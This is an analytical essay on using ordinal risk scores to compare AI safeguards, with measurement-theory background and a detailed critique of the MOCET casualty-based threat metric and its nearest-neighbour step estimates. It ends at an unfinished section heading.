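# Ordinal risk scores for comparing AI safeguards

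## What is scored, and what the score is for

An ordinal risk score ranks dangers by seriousness without stating how large any of them is. Such scores matter in AI safety because developers and evaluators have to choose among safeguards now, while nobody can reliably estimate the harm those safeguards are meant to prevent. If the ranking were reliable, they could still make some of these choices. Which ones they could make depends on what kind of number the score is and what the decision requires.

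### The terms, in one example

Suppose a company offers a chat assistant to the public, and fraudsters use it to write convincing messages to strangers, some of whom then send money. A *scenario* is a description of a way an AI system could lead to harm, such as this one. A *safeguard* is a measure that should lower the chance or size of the harm. Here, the company might train the assistant to refuse requests for fraudulent messages, or check the identity of customers who send very large numbers of requests. A *threat score* is a number that someone gives to a scenario, or to a particular system in it, to express how much harm to expect. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, for example, introduces a metric meant to quantify real-world risks from AI, especially in biosecurity.

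Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, borrow from safety engineering the view that a risk has three parts: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be. Expected harm combines likelihood and consequences in one figure. For misuse of AI, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate it as the number of attempts in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. Suppose that fraudsters make 100,000 attempts a year with the assistant, that one in a thousand succeeds, and that a victim loses $5,000 on average. The expected harm is then $500,000 a year. This is the *baseline risk*, the expected harm before the company adds the safeguard in question. If refusal training would reduce this to $300,000, the *risk reduction* is $200,000.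 If the company adds identity checks afterwards, the baseline for those checks is $300,000, so the baseline depends on which safeguard is being considered and when.

Much of the literature uses "baseline" differently. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), baseline risk is the risk without any use of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chat assistants), and marginal risk is what LLMs add. The two meanings of "baseline" can give very different figures. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% without LLMs' contribution, and at 1.5% if LLMs reached several hypothetical levels of capability. Someone choosing a safeguard for such LLMs starts from the 1.5% risk.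 On these figures, a safeguard that reduces only the LLMs' contribution could remove at most 1.2 percentage points.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

A threat score may be an estimate in dollars or deaths, or a mark out of five. Many organisations, as Touzet and colleagues describe, rate likelihood and impact in categories and then assign numbers to them. These numbers do not support the same arithmetic as a dollar estimate.

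The usual account of the difference comes from Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, was replying to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that had debated for seven years, without agreeing, whether sensations such as loudness can be measured. He argued that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how freely one can replace the numbers with others without losing the information the scale records.

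Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. They show who beat whom, but not by how much. Any numbers in the same order would work as well, so 1, 2, 3 could become 1, 5, 40. The allowed transformations are all strictly increasing functions.

Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, on which equal gaps stand for equal differences in temperature but the zero is a convention. The allowed transformations have the form *x′ = ax + b*, with *a* positive. For instance, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32. A day at 20°C is not twice as warm as a day at 10°C, since in Fahrenheit the same days are 68 and 50.

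Weight is a ratio scale. It has a true zero, and only its unit can change, by multiplying every value by the same positive number. A sack that is twice as heavy as another in kilograms is also twice as heavy in pounds. Expected deaths or dollars a year also form a ratio scale. A *cardinal* score is any score whose gaps or ratios carry meaning, which includes both interval and ratio scales.

This gives a test for numerical claims. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, call a numerical statement meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity is unchanged under every allowed transformation of the scale. In one of their examples, yesterday's maximum temperature was 100°F and today's is 110°F. The ratio is 1.10 in Fahrenheit but 1.15 in Celsius, so the statement "today is 1.10 times as hot as yesterday" fails the test. A statement about the ratio of two temperature *differences*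 passes. In another of their examples, the maxima on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99°F, and the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

The same test applies to threat scores. Suppose four scenarios have ordinal scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5. Only the order matters, so the scores could equally be 1, 5, 8 and 9. The last scenario is worse than the third under both sets of numbers, but the gap between the third and the last is wider than the gap between the second and the third only under the original numbers. Comparisons of averages can also reverse. A system that scores 1 and 5 in two scenarios looks worse on average than a system that scores 2 and 3 (3 against 2.5), but with the new numbers it looks better (5 against 6.5).

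Suppes and Zinnes show that whether an operation is meaningful on a given scale depends on the whole statement in which it is used. On an interval scale, one can meaningfully claim that January was warmer on average than February, but not that Monday's and Tuesday's temperatures add up to more than Wednesday's. Stevens conceded that psychologists often got fruitful results from averaging ordinal data, but warned that the averages go wrong to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, is stricter about the grids in which organisations combine ratings of likelihood and impact, and regards their numbers as mere placeholders for labels.

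The test rules out claims that depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. It does not show whether the ranking itself is correct, so a meaningful statement can still be false.

### Four decisions

People ask for threat scores for different reasons. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a workshop with 22 experts, stresses that an estimate may be good enough for one use but not for another.

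One use of a risk score is to rank scenarios and decide which danger deserves attention first. This seems to require only that the score rise and fall with the true risk, though even a simple ranking requires choosing what to rank by. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. "Dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics" tied for the highest mean severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm within five years at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics, with overlapping confidence intervals.

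A developer may instead want to pick the better of two safeguards. This seems to require ranking two risk reductions rather than two risks, but the developer need not know how large either reduction is.

When a developer has a fixed budget and more candidate safeguards than it can fund, it has to pick a set. That seems to require knowing how much each safeguard reduces risk relative to its cost, and roughly how much it still adds once others are in place.

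Finally, a company or a regulator may have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That decision seems to require an absolute value in the same unit as the limit. California's SB 53, for instance, a law on the most capable AI systems, defines catastrophic risk in terms of death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A ranking can't be compared with such a figure, since even the lowest-ranked of ten scenarios may exceed it. Comparing absolute estimates with a limit can also be delicate. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes under business as usual, and five of them more than 10% with pragmatic safeguards in place. The researchers caution that small changes in the wording of the severity scale could move individual risks across the 10% line, which was only a reference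 level.

### Why the absolute values are rough

Analysts can check a flood model against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can check a model of catastrophic AI harm this way, because the catastrophes have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. Analysts rely on expert judgement instead, and experts can come to agree more without anyone knowing whether their estimates have become more accurate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a follow-up to the biosecurity survey, forecasters saw one another's answers and the results of a randomised trial on laboratory skills. Most of them then slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak, and the range of forecasts narrowed markedly, but there is no outbreak record to check the narrower range against.

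Harm can be hard to estimate even when events are frequent. Cybercrime happens every day, yet the estimate Anterola and colleagues adopt for its worldwide cost, about $500 billion a year, has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about one-thirtieth of the central estimate. Under-reporting, narrower coverage and differences in what is counted explain some of the gap. The larger figure includes spending on defence but excludes stolen intellectual property.

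The definition of the event matters just as much for probabilities. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a given interaction with an AI system causes harm from the chance that at least one interaction does so during the year. For a system with a one in ten million chance of causing harm in each conversation, the chance of at least one harm over ten million independent conversations is about 63%.

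Errors also compound along a chain of events. A severe scenario usually requires several steps to succeed, so its probability is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. An analyst who overestimates each of five chances by 60% will overestimate the scenario's probability more than tenfold, because 1.6 to the fifth power is about 10.5. Jackson and colleagues observe that an AI system's capabilities tend to move together, so a system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Someone who underrates it at one step may well underrate it throughout, in which case the errors would not partly cancel as errors in opposite directions would. Most current risk models, however, assume independence. Modelling the links is laborious, because five quantities form ten pairs and ten quantities form forty-five.

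The systems themselves also change. Anterola and colleagues report results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Two leading systems released in February 2026 never completed it in ten tries each. Of two released in April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it twice in ten tries and Anthropic's Mythos Preview six times. An earlier report on Mythos Preview had given three. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, and the success rate rises with the amount of computation testers allow.

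Attackers and defenders also adapt, sometimes during a single attack, but most risk models are snapshots of one likely line of attack against one assumed defence, according to Jackson and colleagues. Methods from older industries are hard to apply here. Engineers can estimate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, note that modern AI systems can't be divided into components in this way and can fail in ways their designers never anticipated. They recommend coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. Users of an order-of-magnitude estimate trust it only to within about a factor of ten.

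### Why the order might survive

Jackson and colleagues express the hope behind ordinal scores, which is that two risk models may give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank interventions A, B and C in the same order. They regard such agreement as a positive signal and suggest that it may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy.

The fraud example shows a good reason for this hope. Suppose the company does not know whether fraudsters make 10,000 attempts a year or a million. If both safeguards lower only the chance that an attempt succeeds, and not the number of attempts, the same unknown number multiplies the remaining risk under each. The safeguard that leaves less risk at 10,000 attempts therefore also leaves less at a million, and the ratio between the two risks stays the same. An error that inflates large risks by a larger factor than small ones changes the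 ratios but still preserves the order.

Errors that differ from one estimate to the next can reverse a ranking if the scenarios are close enough. If two scenarios truly differ by a factor of 1,000, estimates that are each wrong by up to a factor of ten will still rank them correctly, because the errors can shrink the gap by at most a factor of 100. If the scenarios differ by a factor of three, the same errors can reverse their order. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence of a correct ranking when the models draw on the same experts or assumptions, because they may share a mistake about the order.

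## A threat score that claims only to rank: Monte Carlo Expected Threat

*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, a November 2025 paper by Joseph Kim and Saahith Potluri of the Johns Hopkins University School of Medicine, expresses the danger of an AI model's answers in casualties. Kim and Potluri concede that these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but maintain that the metric still ranks threats reliably and is reliable for assessing safeguards.

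Existing benchmarks mostly measure what a model knows about biology or chemistry, but Kim and Potluri wanted a figure closer to real harm. They consider a novice without state backing who asks a model for instructions and follows them. They divide such an attack into four stages (research, procurement, building and deployment) and score only building, which they consider the main bottleneck.

### From an answer to a number of casualties

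The evaluator first splits the model's written answer into steps. Each step either succeeds or fails, and the attempt as a whole succeeds only if every step does. If step *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ*, and the steps are independent, an answer with *n* steps succeeds with probability

*P* = *p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₙ*

Twenty steps that each succeed 80% of the time, for example, all succeed about 1.2% of the time.

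Nobody has carried out the steps, so the evaluator has to estimate these probabilities from something else. Kim and Potluri use a text embedding, a program that turns a passage into a long list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. For each step, they find the *k* nearest items in a collection whose outcomes they know, and take the share that succeeded:

*pᵢ* ≈ (successes among the *k* nearest items) / *k*

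Their case study uses *k* = 20, so a step with 16 successes among its 20 neighbours gets a probability of 80%. Their appendix describes the collection as steps that people have carried out before, but they checked the method on benchmarks of academic and technical questions, where success means a correct answer. The estimates were significantly higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones at *k* = 10, 20 and 40.

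The probability of success is then weighted by harm. The weight *W* is the average number of casualties, deaths and injuries together, in past attacks with the same agent. The name "Monte Carlo" refers to simulating many attempts at random and averaging the results, which would matter if the harm varied from one attempt to the next. With a fixed weight, the average is simply a product:

MOCET score = *W* × *P*

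Cumulative MOCET score = *r* × *W* × *P*

Here *r* is the number of incidents a year, which Kim and Potluri set at 30. The cumulative score has the same form as the expected harm in the fraud example, with casualties in place of dollars. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* computes a similar product for nine scenarios of AI-assisted cyberattack.

The yearly rate is based on shootings rather than biological or chemical attacks. Kim and Potluri describe it as the number of mass murders in the United States in 2017, but their source, the FBI's *Active Shooter Incidents in the United States in 2016 and 2017* (2018), lists 30 "active shooter incidents" for that year, in which someone with a firearm was killing or trying to kill people in a populated area. Only 20 of the 50 incidents in the two years met the federal definition of a mass killing, which requires three or more people killed. Using this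 rate assumes that as many people would follow a model's instructions each year as now carry out such shootings. The rate is also unstable. The FBI's *Active Shooter Incidents in the United States 2024* lists 48 incidents for 2023 and 24 for 2024. Like the unknown number of fraud attempts, the rate affects the yearly totals but not their order.

### One small model, two scores

Kim and Potluri tried the metric on one system, a version of Llama-3-8B that others had fine-tuned on the public dataset Dolphin 2.9, which weakened its safety guardrails. They chose it because a person without much computing power could run it. Llama-3-8B dates from 2024 and was small even then, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

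They report scores for anthrax and for sarin, a nerve agent they count among bioweapons. They also asked two annotators with PhD-level training to rate independently how likely the model's instructions were to succeed. The table gives their results, followed by the scores the same formula gives with the annotators' figures.

| | Sarin | Anthrax | Sarin ÷ anthrax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average casualties per past event | 2,315 | 49.6 | 47 |
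| Computed chance of success | 0.82% | 1.18% | 0.7 |
| MOCET score | 18.94 | 0.58 | 33 |
| Cumulative score, per year | 568.17 | 17.50 | 32 |
| Annotators' chance of success | 0.5% | 16.5% | 0.03 |
| Score with annotators' chances | 11.6 | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| The same, counting deaths only | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

The annotators' estimate of the chance that the anthrax instructions would work was about 14 times the formula's, and their estimate for the sarin instructions was somewhat lower than the formula's. With these estimates, sarin still scores higher, but the ratio between the two scores falls from about 33 to about 1.4, so in this one comparison the ranking was more robust than the values.

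Past sarin attacks caused 47 times as many casualties on average as past anthrax attacks, so sarin ranks first unless the anthrax instructions are more than 47 times as likely to succeed as the sarin instructions. The computed chances differ by a factor of only 1.4 and the annotators' by a factor of 33. The order therefore comes almost entirely from the historical record, and the model's answers could have been much better or worse without changing it. Ricin, a third agent in the casualty table, is a more extreme case. It averages 0.55 casualties per event, so even instructions that were certain to work would score 0.55, just below the 0.58 for anthrax instructions with about a one in 85 chance of success.

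The weights also count a death and an injury as one casualty each, a choice that no measurement can settle. Counting only deaths gives an average of 375 for sarin and 13.5 for anthrax, a ratio of 28. With the annotators' chances of success, anthrax then moves ahead of sarin. This is a *rank reversal*, in which two options change places because a scale, test or assumption has changed. With the computed chances of success, sarin would stay ahead by a factor of about 19.

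Each average also rests on only a few events, five for sarin and six for anthrax, all described as "major". An average over major events probably overstates the harm from a typical successful attempt, and there is no reason why it should do so equally for every agent. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sets its thresholds from a broader record that includes plots that never led to an attack. About 55% of cases in one of its domains ended in actual use of a weapon, compared with about 7% in another, and in two domains no case caused 100 or more casualties.

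Gun violence shows how much a few events can move such an average. Kim and Potluri suggest comparing a MOCET score with 18.86 casualties per shooting, the average from the FBI's figures for 2016 and 2017. Three of the 50 shootings account for 695 of the 943 casualties, and the other 47 average about five. The comparison also treats the score as an absolute value, and an order-of-magnitude estimate is barely precise enough for that. Kim and Potluri also suggest comparing the cumulative score with the 44,534 deaths in motor vehicle traffic. That comparison has the same problem, and it compares deaths and injuries with deaths alone.

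Kim and Potluri also infer from the non-zero scores that open models can meaningfully lower the barriers for malicious actors. The scores don't show this, because each is a product over the steps of an attack and, with 20 neighbours per step, can be zero only if all 20 neighbours of some step failed. To show that the model makes an attack easier, they would have to compare its score with what a novice could achieve without it. They would also need to score the original model to show that fine-tuning made the model more dangerous. They compare the two versions only on ordinary benchmarks, where the fine-tuned one did slightly worse (57.15% against 63.77% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 65.99% against 71.01% on a test of hazardous biology). They take this as a sign that benchmarks miss the danger, but without a MOCET score for the original model, they haven't measured any increase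 in danger that the benchmarks could have missed.

### The argument for reliability

In their discussion of limitations, Kim and Potluri grant that the score is only as accurate as its step probabilities and casualty weights, and that both need more real-world data. The result should therefore count as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Yet they write that the metric is "inherently a monotonic measurement and thus reliable for assessing safety measures".

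The argument seems to be that the values may be wrong by a factor of ten or so, but the score never moves in the opposite direction to the threat. A safeguard that lowers the score would therefore lower the threat, and of two safeguards for the same scenario, the one that leaves the lower score would leave the lower threat. This follows if the score is monotonic in the true threat. Whether it is depends on how the errors in the estimates behave.

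### What a 10% error does

When describing their method, Kim and Potluri are more confident about the values. They call the framework robust because a deviation of about 10% in the step probabilities leads to an error of only about 1% in the final score. This would make the score far more accurate than an order-of-magnitude estimate, but their derivation supports only a narrower claim.

It starts from steps that have different probabilities, and asks what happens if an analyst replaces them all with their average, *p*. Let *αᵢ* be the difference between the probability of step *i* and that average. Taking logarithms and expanding them gives

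*P* ≈ *pⁿ* × exp(−(*α₁*² + … + *αₙ*²) / 2*p*²)

Deviations from an average add up to zero, so only their squares contribute to the error. If every step deviates by 10% of *p*, each contributes 0.1² / 2, or 0.5%. The error is therefore 1% for two steps and about 10% for 20. Multiplying the probabilities directly confirms the 20-step estimate. With ten steps at 1.1*p* and ten at 0.9*p*, the product is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, times the value that the average would give.

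An error of 10% would still be small. But the derivation covers only the spread of the true probabilities around a correctly estimated mean. The case study uses a separate estimate for each step, so the error from averaging does not arise. The important error there is the difference between each step's estimated and true probability.

If every estimate is 10% too high, the errors multiply, and the result over 20 steps is too high by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. For example, an evaluator who puts each step at 88% when the truth is 80% will compute a success rate of 7.8% instead of 1.2%. Over 25 steps the factor exceeds ten. If the errors are independent, with a typical size of 10%, they partly cancel, and the result over 20 steps is typically off by a factor of about 1.6.

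The disagreement over anthrax is consistent with a shared bias. Kim and Potluri do not report how many steps the instructions had. If there were 20, their 1.18% corresponds to an average of 80% per step, and the annotators' 16.5% to 91%. A modest disagreement about each step would then explain the whole 14-fold gap. Nobody tested the instructions, so the two annotators may be the ones who were wrong.

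Even a shared bias can change the order. Suppose that one set of instructions has ten steps and a true success rate of 2%, and another has 30 steps and a true rate of 0.5%. An evaluator who overestimates each step's chance of success by 10% will inflate the rate for the shorter set by a factor of 2.6 and the rate for the longer one by a factor of 17. The estimates are then 5.2% and 8.7%, which reverses the true order.

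Dependence between steps can cause even larger errors. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of multi-step tasks for AI agents, gives a simple example in which one hidden condition decides every attempt. If that condition holds with probability *r*, two steps both succeed with probability *r*, whereas the product rule gives *r*². Similarly, if the novice's general competence alone decided whether each step succeeded, 20 steps at 80% each would all succeed 80% of the time, not the 1.2% given by the product rule. Real cases presumably lie between these extremes.

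Some evidence of such biases in practice comes from a related technique, the milestone method, which estimates whether an AI agent can complete a long task by testing it on successive parts. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* found that the method underestimates the true success rate for many real-world tasks because of its constraining assumptions. An underestimate that affects many tasks but not all can change their ranking.

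### A monotonic formula and a monotonic measurement

The MOCET formula is monotonic. If a step's chance of success, the casualty weight or the yearly rate increases while the other factors stay the same, the product either rises or doesn't change. This follows from multiplication alone, so no data could refute it.

For the *measurement* to be monotonic, the score must rise and fall with the actual threat, so the estimates that enter the formula must rise and fall with the true probabilities. Kim and Potluri show that the formula is monotonic, but they attribute this property to the measurement. Their check on benchmark questions gives only partial support. Correct answers receive higher estimates on average, but many pairs of answers could still be ranked in the wrong order. The check also uses exam questions, while the score is about physical steps that a novice has to carry out.

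The link may well fail at the nearest-neighbour method, because similar wording need not mean similar chances of success. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested several embedding programs, including all-mpnet-base-v2, which Kim and Potluri use. Given a sentence, each program had to choose between a paraphrase and a simple negation of it. All-mpnet-base-v2 chose the paraphrase 71.45% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a harder test with three options, which mixed negations with words of opposite meaning, it scored 31.32%, slightly below the 33.33% expected from guessing. Larger programs did better, with the best reaching 81.78% on the harder test, so a better embedding could reduce the problem.

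Other embeddings also handle small changes badly. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences that differ by two words have a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 widely used embedding programs on financial texts and found that they are generally poor at capturing numerical details such as the difference between 2% and 20% growth. An instruction with a wrong number or a misplaced "not" may fail every time, yet have almost the same neighbours as the correct instruction and so almost the same estimate.

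This matters most when someone compares safeguards, because safeguards change the text in different ways. Suppose an answer has five steps, and the true and estimated probabilities of success are both 80% for each step. The whole answer then has a 33% chance of success. Safeguard A makes the model get one crucial detail wrong. The true probability for that step falls to 10% and for the whole answer to 4%, but the wording barely changes, so the estimate for the whole answer stays at 33%. Safeguard B makes two steps vaguer. The true probability for each of them falls to 70% and the estimate to 60%, so the true probability for the whole answer falls to 25% and the estimate to 18%. The score therefore ranks B as safer, although A leaves only about a sixth as much risk. The formula works correctly in both cases, so the wrong ranking comes from the step estimates.

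Two features of the procedure add to the problem. With 20 neighbours, each estimate is a multiple of five percentage points, so a small improvement may not change it. The score also depends on how the evaluator divides the answer into steps. Ten steps estimated at 90% each give a product of 35%. If the evaluator joins them in pairs and estimates each of the five longer steps at 90%, the same answer scores 59%. A longer step should have a lower probability, but the nearest-neighbour method doesn't ensure this. A safeguard that makes the model's answers shorter could therefore raise the score without making anyone more dangerous.

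The same problem arises in medicine, where researchers who cannot wait for deaths in a drug trial often measure a stand-in, called a surrogate endpoint. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug against ventricular arrhythmias, which are irregular heartbeats associated with cardiac death. The drug reduced the arrhythmias and regulators approved it, but later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. In this "surrogate paradox", the stand-in rises with the true outcome across patients, yet a treatment that improves the stand-in makes the outcome worse. Likewise, a threat score could generally be higher for more dangerous models but still mislead about a particular safeguard, if that safeguard affects the score and the harm by different routes.

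A comparison is more reliable when both safeguards act on the same model, leave the number of steps unchanged, and degrade the same steps in the same way. The errors in their estimates should then be similar, so the lower score probably does belong to the lower threat. An experiment could test how often this holds by applying several safeguards to one model and comparing the order of their scores with an independent ranking, such as one by a panel of experts. Kim and Potluri compare no safeguards, so their claim that the metric is reliable for comparing safeguards rests on the form of the formula.

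### Novices who check and try again

Kim and Potluri acknowledge assuming that the novice in their model cannot check facts, does not request several answers and choose the best, and does not ask follow-up questions. They also assume that correct information is enough to estimate the risk, which leaves out the manual skill that a randomised trial with novices in a laboratory was designed to examine.

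Relaxing these assumptions can change which safeguard looks better. Suppose one safeguard makes the model refuse nine requests in ten at random, and another lets every request through but makes the answers 70% less likely to work. For a novice who asks once, the refusals leave 10% of the baseline risk and the poorer answers leave 30%. A novice who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting past the refusals. If the poorer answers contain the same mistakes each time, they still leave 30% of the baseline risk. But a novice who can check facts might correct the mistakes, and then the refusals could be the better choice again.

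Repeated attempts at the task itself matter just as much, and their effect depends on what happens after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a task with *k* steps, each with the same small probability *p* of success, and a limit of *B* attempts in total, where each attempt is at a single step. If every failure sends the person or agent back to the beginning, the chance of finishing is about *Bpᵏ*. If a failure uses up an attempt but earlier progress is kept, the chance is about (*Bp*)*ᵏ* / *k*!. With four steps, a one in a thousand chance of success at each and 100 attempts, the chance of finishing is about one in ten billion in the first case and four in a million in the second. The MOCET formula would give both tasks the same probability of success, one in a trillion, although the second is some 40,000 times as likely to be completed.

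The score also depends only on the text of the answers, so it can't reflect safeguards that change only who receives them. If the company in the fraud example checked the identity of its heaviest users, the score would stay the same however many fraudsters the checks kept out. If the company trained its assistant to refuse, the score could reflect that, but an evaluator would have to enter a zero for each refusal by hand because the formula needs at least one step.

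## What a ranking of threats settles about safeguards

A safeguard's value depends on both the size of the harm and the share of it that the safeguard removes, so even a threat score that ranked every scenario correctly would not rank the safeguards.

### The largest threat and the best safeguard

Suppose the company with the chat assistant faces two scenarios: fraudsters use the assistant to write messages to strangers, which costs victims $500,000 a year, or to write false invoices to small firms, which costs $300,000 a year. The company can afford one new filter. A message filter would prevent only 10% of the losses, or $50,000 a year, because the messages look like ordinary letters. False invoices are easier to recognise, so an invoice filter would prevent 60%, or $180,000 a year. If the company deals with the worse scenario first, it buys the message filter and prevents $130,000 less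 in losses each year than it could have, even though it ranked the two scenarios correctly.

A ranking of threats orders them by baseline risk. To rank safeguards, we need to compare the risk reduction from each one, which is the baseline risk multiplied by the share of it that the safeguard removes. The invoice filter removes six times as large a share as the message filter, so the message filter is the better choice only if the messages do more than six times as much harm as the invoices. A ranking of threats can show that the messages do more harm, but not whether they do more than six times as much.

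Many safeguards also act on several scenarios at once. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that a single model capability may open up several paths to harm, and that developers can then aim their safeguards at that capability. To compare such safeguards, a developer has to add up each one's reductions across all the scenarios. These totals are enough for choosing one safeguard but not several, because working down a priority list doesn't maximise the total reduction when the reductions are correlated, as Cox (2009) explains in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*

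### When the order of the harms is enough

Now suppose the company trusts the order of the harms but not the dollar figures. Number the scenarios from the most harmful to the least, and let *x₁*, *x₂* and so on stand for their baseline risks, all in the same unit. The company knows that

*x₁* ≥ *x₂* ≥ … ≥ *xₙ* ≥ 0

and nothing else about them. It is choosing between safeguards A and B, which cost the same. In scenario *i*, A removes a share *aᵢ* of the risk and B removes a share *bᵢ*, so A's total risk reduction is *a₁x₁* + … + *aₙxₙ*, and B's is the same sum with *b* in place of *a*.

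A is at least as good as B for every set of harms in this order exactly when

*a₁* + … + *aₖ* ≥ *b₁* + … + *bₖ* for every *k* from 1 to *n*.

In other words, if one adds up the shares starting from the worst scenario, A's running total must never fall below B's. This is a form of *dominance*, meaning that one option is at least as good as another under every set of values consistent with what is known. *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-attribute Choice* (Baucells, Carrasco and Hogarth, 2005) distinguishes this "cumulative" dominance from simple dominance, which would require A to do at least as well as B in each scenario separately.

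The proof uses a rearrangement known as summation by parts. Let *dᵢ* = *aᵢ* − *bᵢ* be A's lead in scenario *i*, and let *Dₖ* = *d₁* + … + *dₖ* be its lead over the first *k* scenarios together. A's total reduction exceeds B's by *d₁x₁* + … + *dₙxₙ*. Since *d₁* = *D₁* and every later *dᵢ* equals *Dᵢ* − *Dᵢ₋₁*, one can substitute and collect the terms that contain each *D*:

*d₁x₁* + … + *dₙxₙ* = *D₁*(*x₁* − *x₂*) + *D₂*(*x₂* − *x₃*) + … + *Dₙ₋₁*(*xₙ₋₁* − *xₙ*) + *Dₙxₙ*

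The harms are in descending order, so no bracket is negative, and neither is *xₙ*. If no *Dₖ* is negative either, the sum is at least zero, so A is at least as good as B.

For the converse, suppose *Dₖ* is negative for some *k*. Let the first *k* harms equal 1 and the rest equal 0, which is consistent with the order. A's lead is then *Dₖ*, so B is better for these harms and A does not dominate.

The rearrangement splits the harms into layers. Harms of 100, 50 and 10, for example, split into a layer of 50 in the worst scenario alone, one of 40 in each of the two worst, and one of 10 in all three. Any harms that follow the ranking can be split this way, so a safeguard that does at least as well as another on every possible layer also does at least as well overall.

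Decision analysts trace the result to Peter Fishburn, whose book *Decision and Value Theory* appeared in 1964. His paper *Analysis of Decisions with Incomplete Knowledge of Probabilities* (1965) covers cases where people cannot measure the probabilities of future events precisely but can state inequalities among them. The expected utility of a strategy is a sum of probabilities times utilities, so ordered probabilities have the same role there as ordered harms have here. In *Ranking with Partial Information* (1985), Kirkwood and Sarin studied options scored on several criteria whose exact weights are unknown. They derived conditions for deciding whether this partial information is enough to rank two options, and applied their method to materials for containing nuclear waste.

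These authors had a practical reason to settle for an order, since people who disagree about numbers may still agree on a ranking. Baucells and colleagues give the example of a hiring committee whose members disagree about how much each quality of a candidate should count but agree on which qualities matter more. Punkka (2012), in *Rank-based information in multiattribute decision and efficiency analysis*, notes that this can happen even when group members disagree about the right scale. Experts on AI risk could likewise rank scenarios in the same order even if their estimates of annual harm differed by factors of ten. They would still need to order all the harms by one standard, which is harder when one scenario causes financial losses and another causes deaths.

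### Two cases

In an example with three scenarios, safeguard B removes 20% of the risk in the worst one, 50% in the second and 40% in the third. The table compares B with two versions of safeguard A that differ only in how much risk they remove in the least harmful scenario.

| Shares removed | Worst scenario | Worst two, added | All three, added |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
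| A, version 1: 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| A, version 2: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Version 1 dominates B. It never removes less than B when the harms are in this order, even though B removes more of the risk in two of the three scenarios. If the harms are 100, 50 and 10, version 1 removes 77 and B removes 49. If all three harms are 100, both remove 110.

Version 2 is behind B in the last column, so it doesn't dominate B. With harms of 100, 50 and 10, version 2 removes 76 and is still far better than B, but with three harms of 100 it removes only 100, while B removes 110. B doesn't dominate version 2 either, because B is behind in the first column.

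If two risk models rank the scenarios in the same order and use the same figure for the share that each safeguard removes, neither can rate B above version 1, because version 1 dominates B. This holds however much their estimates of damage differ. Version 2 does not dominate B, so the same two models could differ on which of those safeguards is better.

The guarantee fails if the order of the scenarios is wrong. Suppose the second scenario is actually the worst. In the true order, the shares are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 for A and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 for B, so B leads in the worst scenario and A no longer dominates. If experts can't tell which of the top two scenarios is worse, A has to pass the test in both orders. Punkka developed methods for such incomplete rankings, in which people might say only that two items are among the three most important.

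The list of scenarios may also be incomplete. Suppose the company overlooked a fourth scenario, less harmful than the other three. B could outperform A in the fourth by as much as A's lead across all three listed scenarios without overturning the result. Version 1 and B are tied across those three, so version 1 would stop dominating if B removed even slightly more of the risk in the fourth than version 1 did.

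### What must be known about the safeguards

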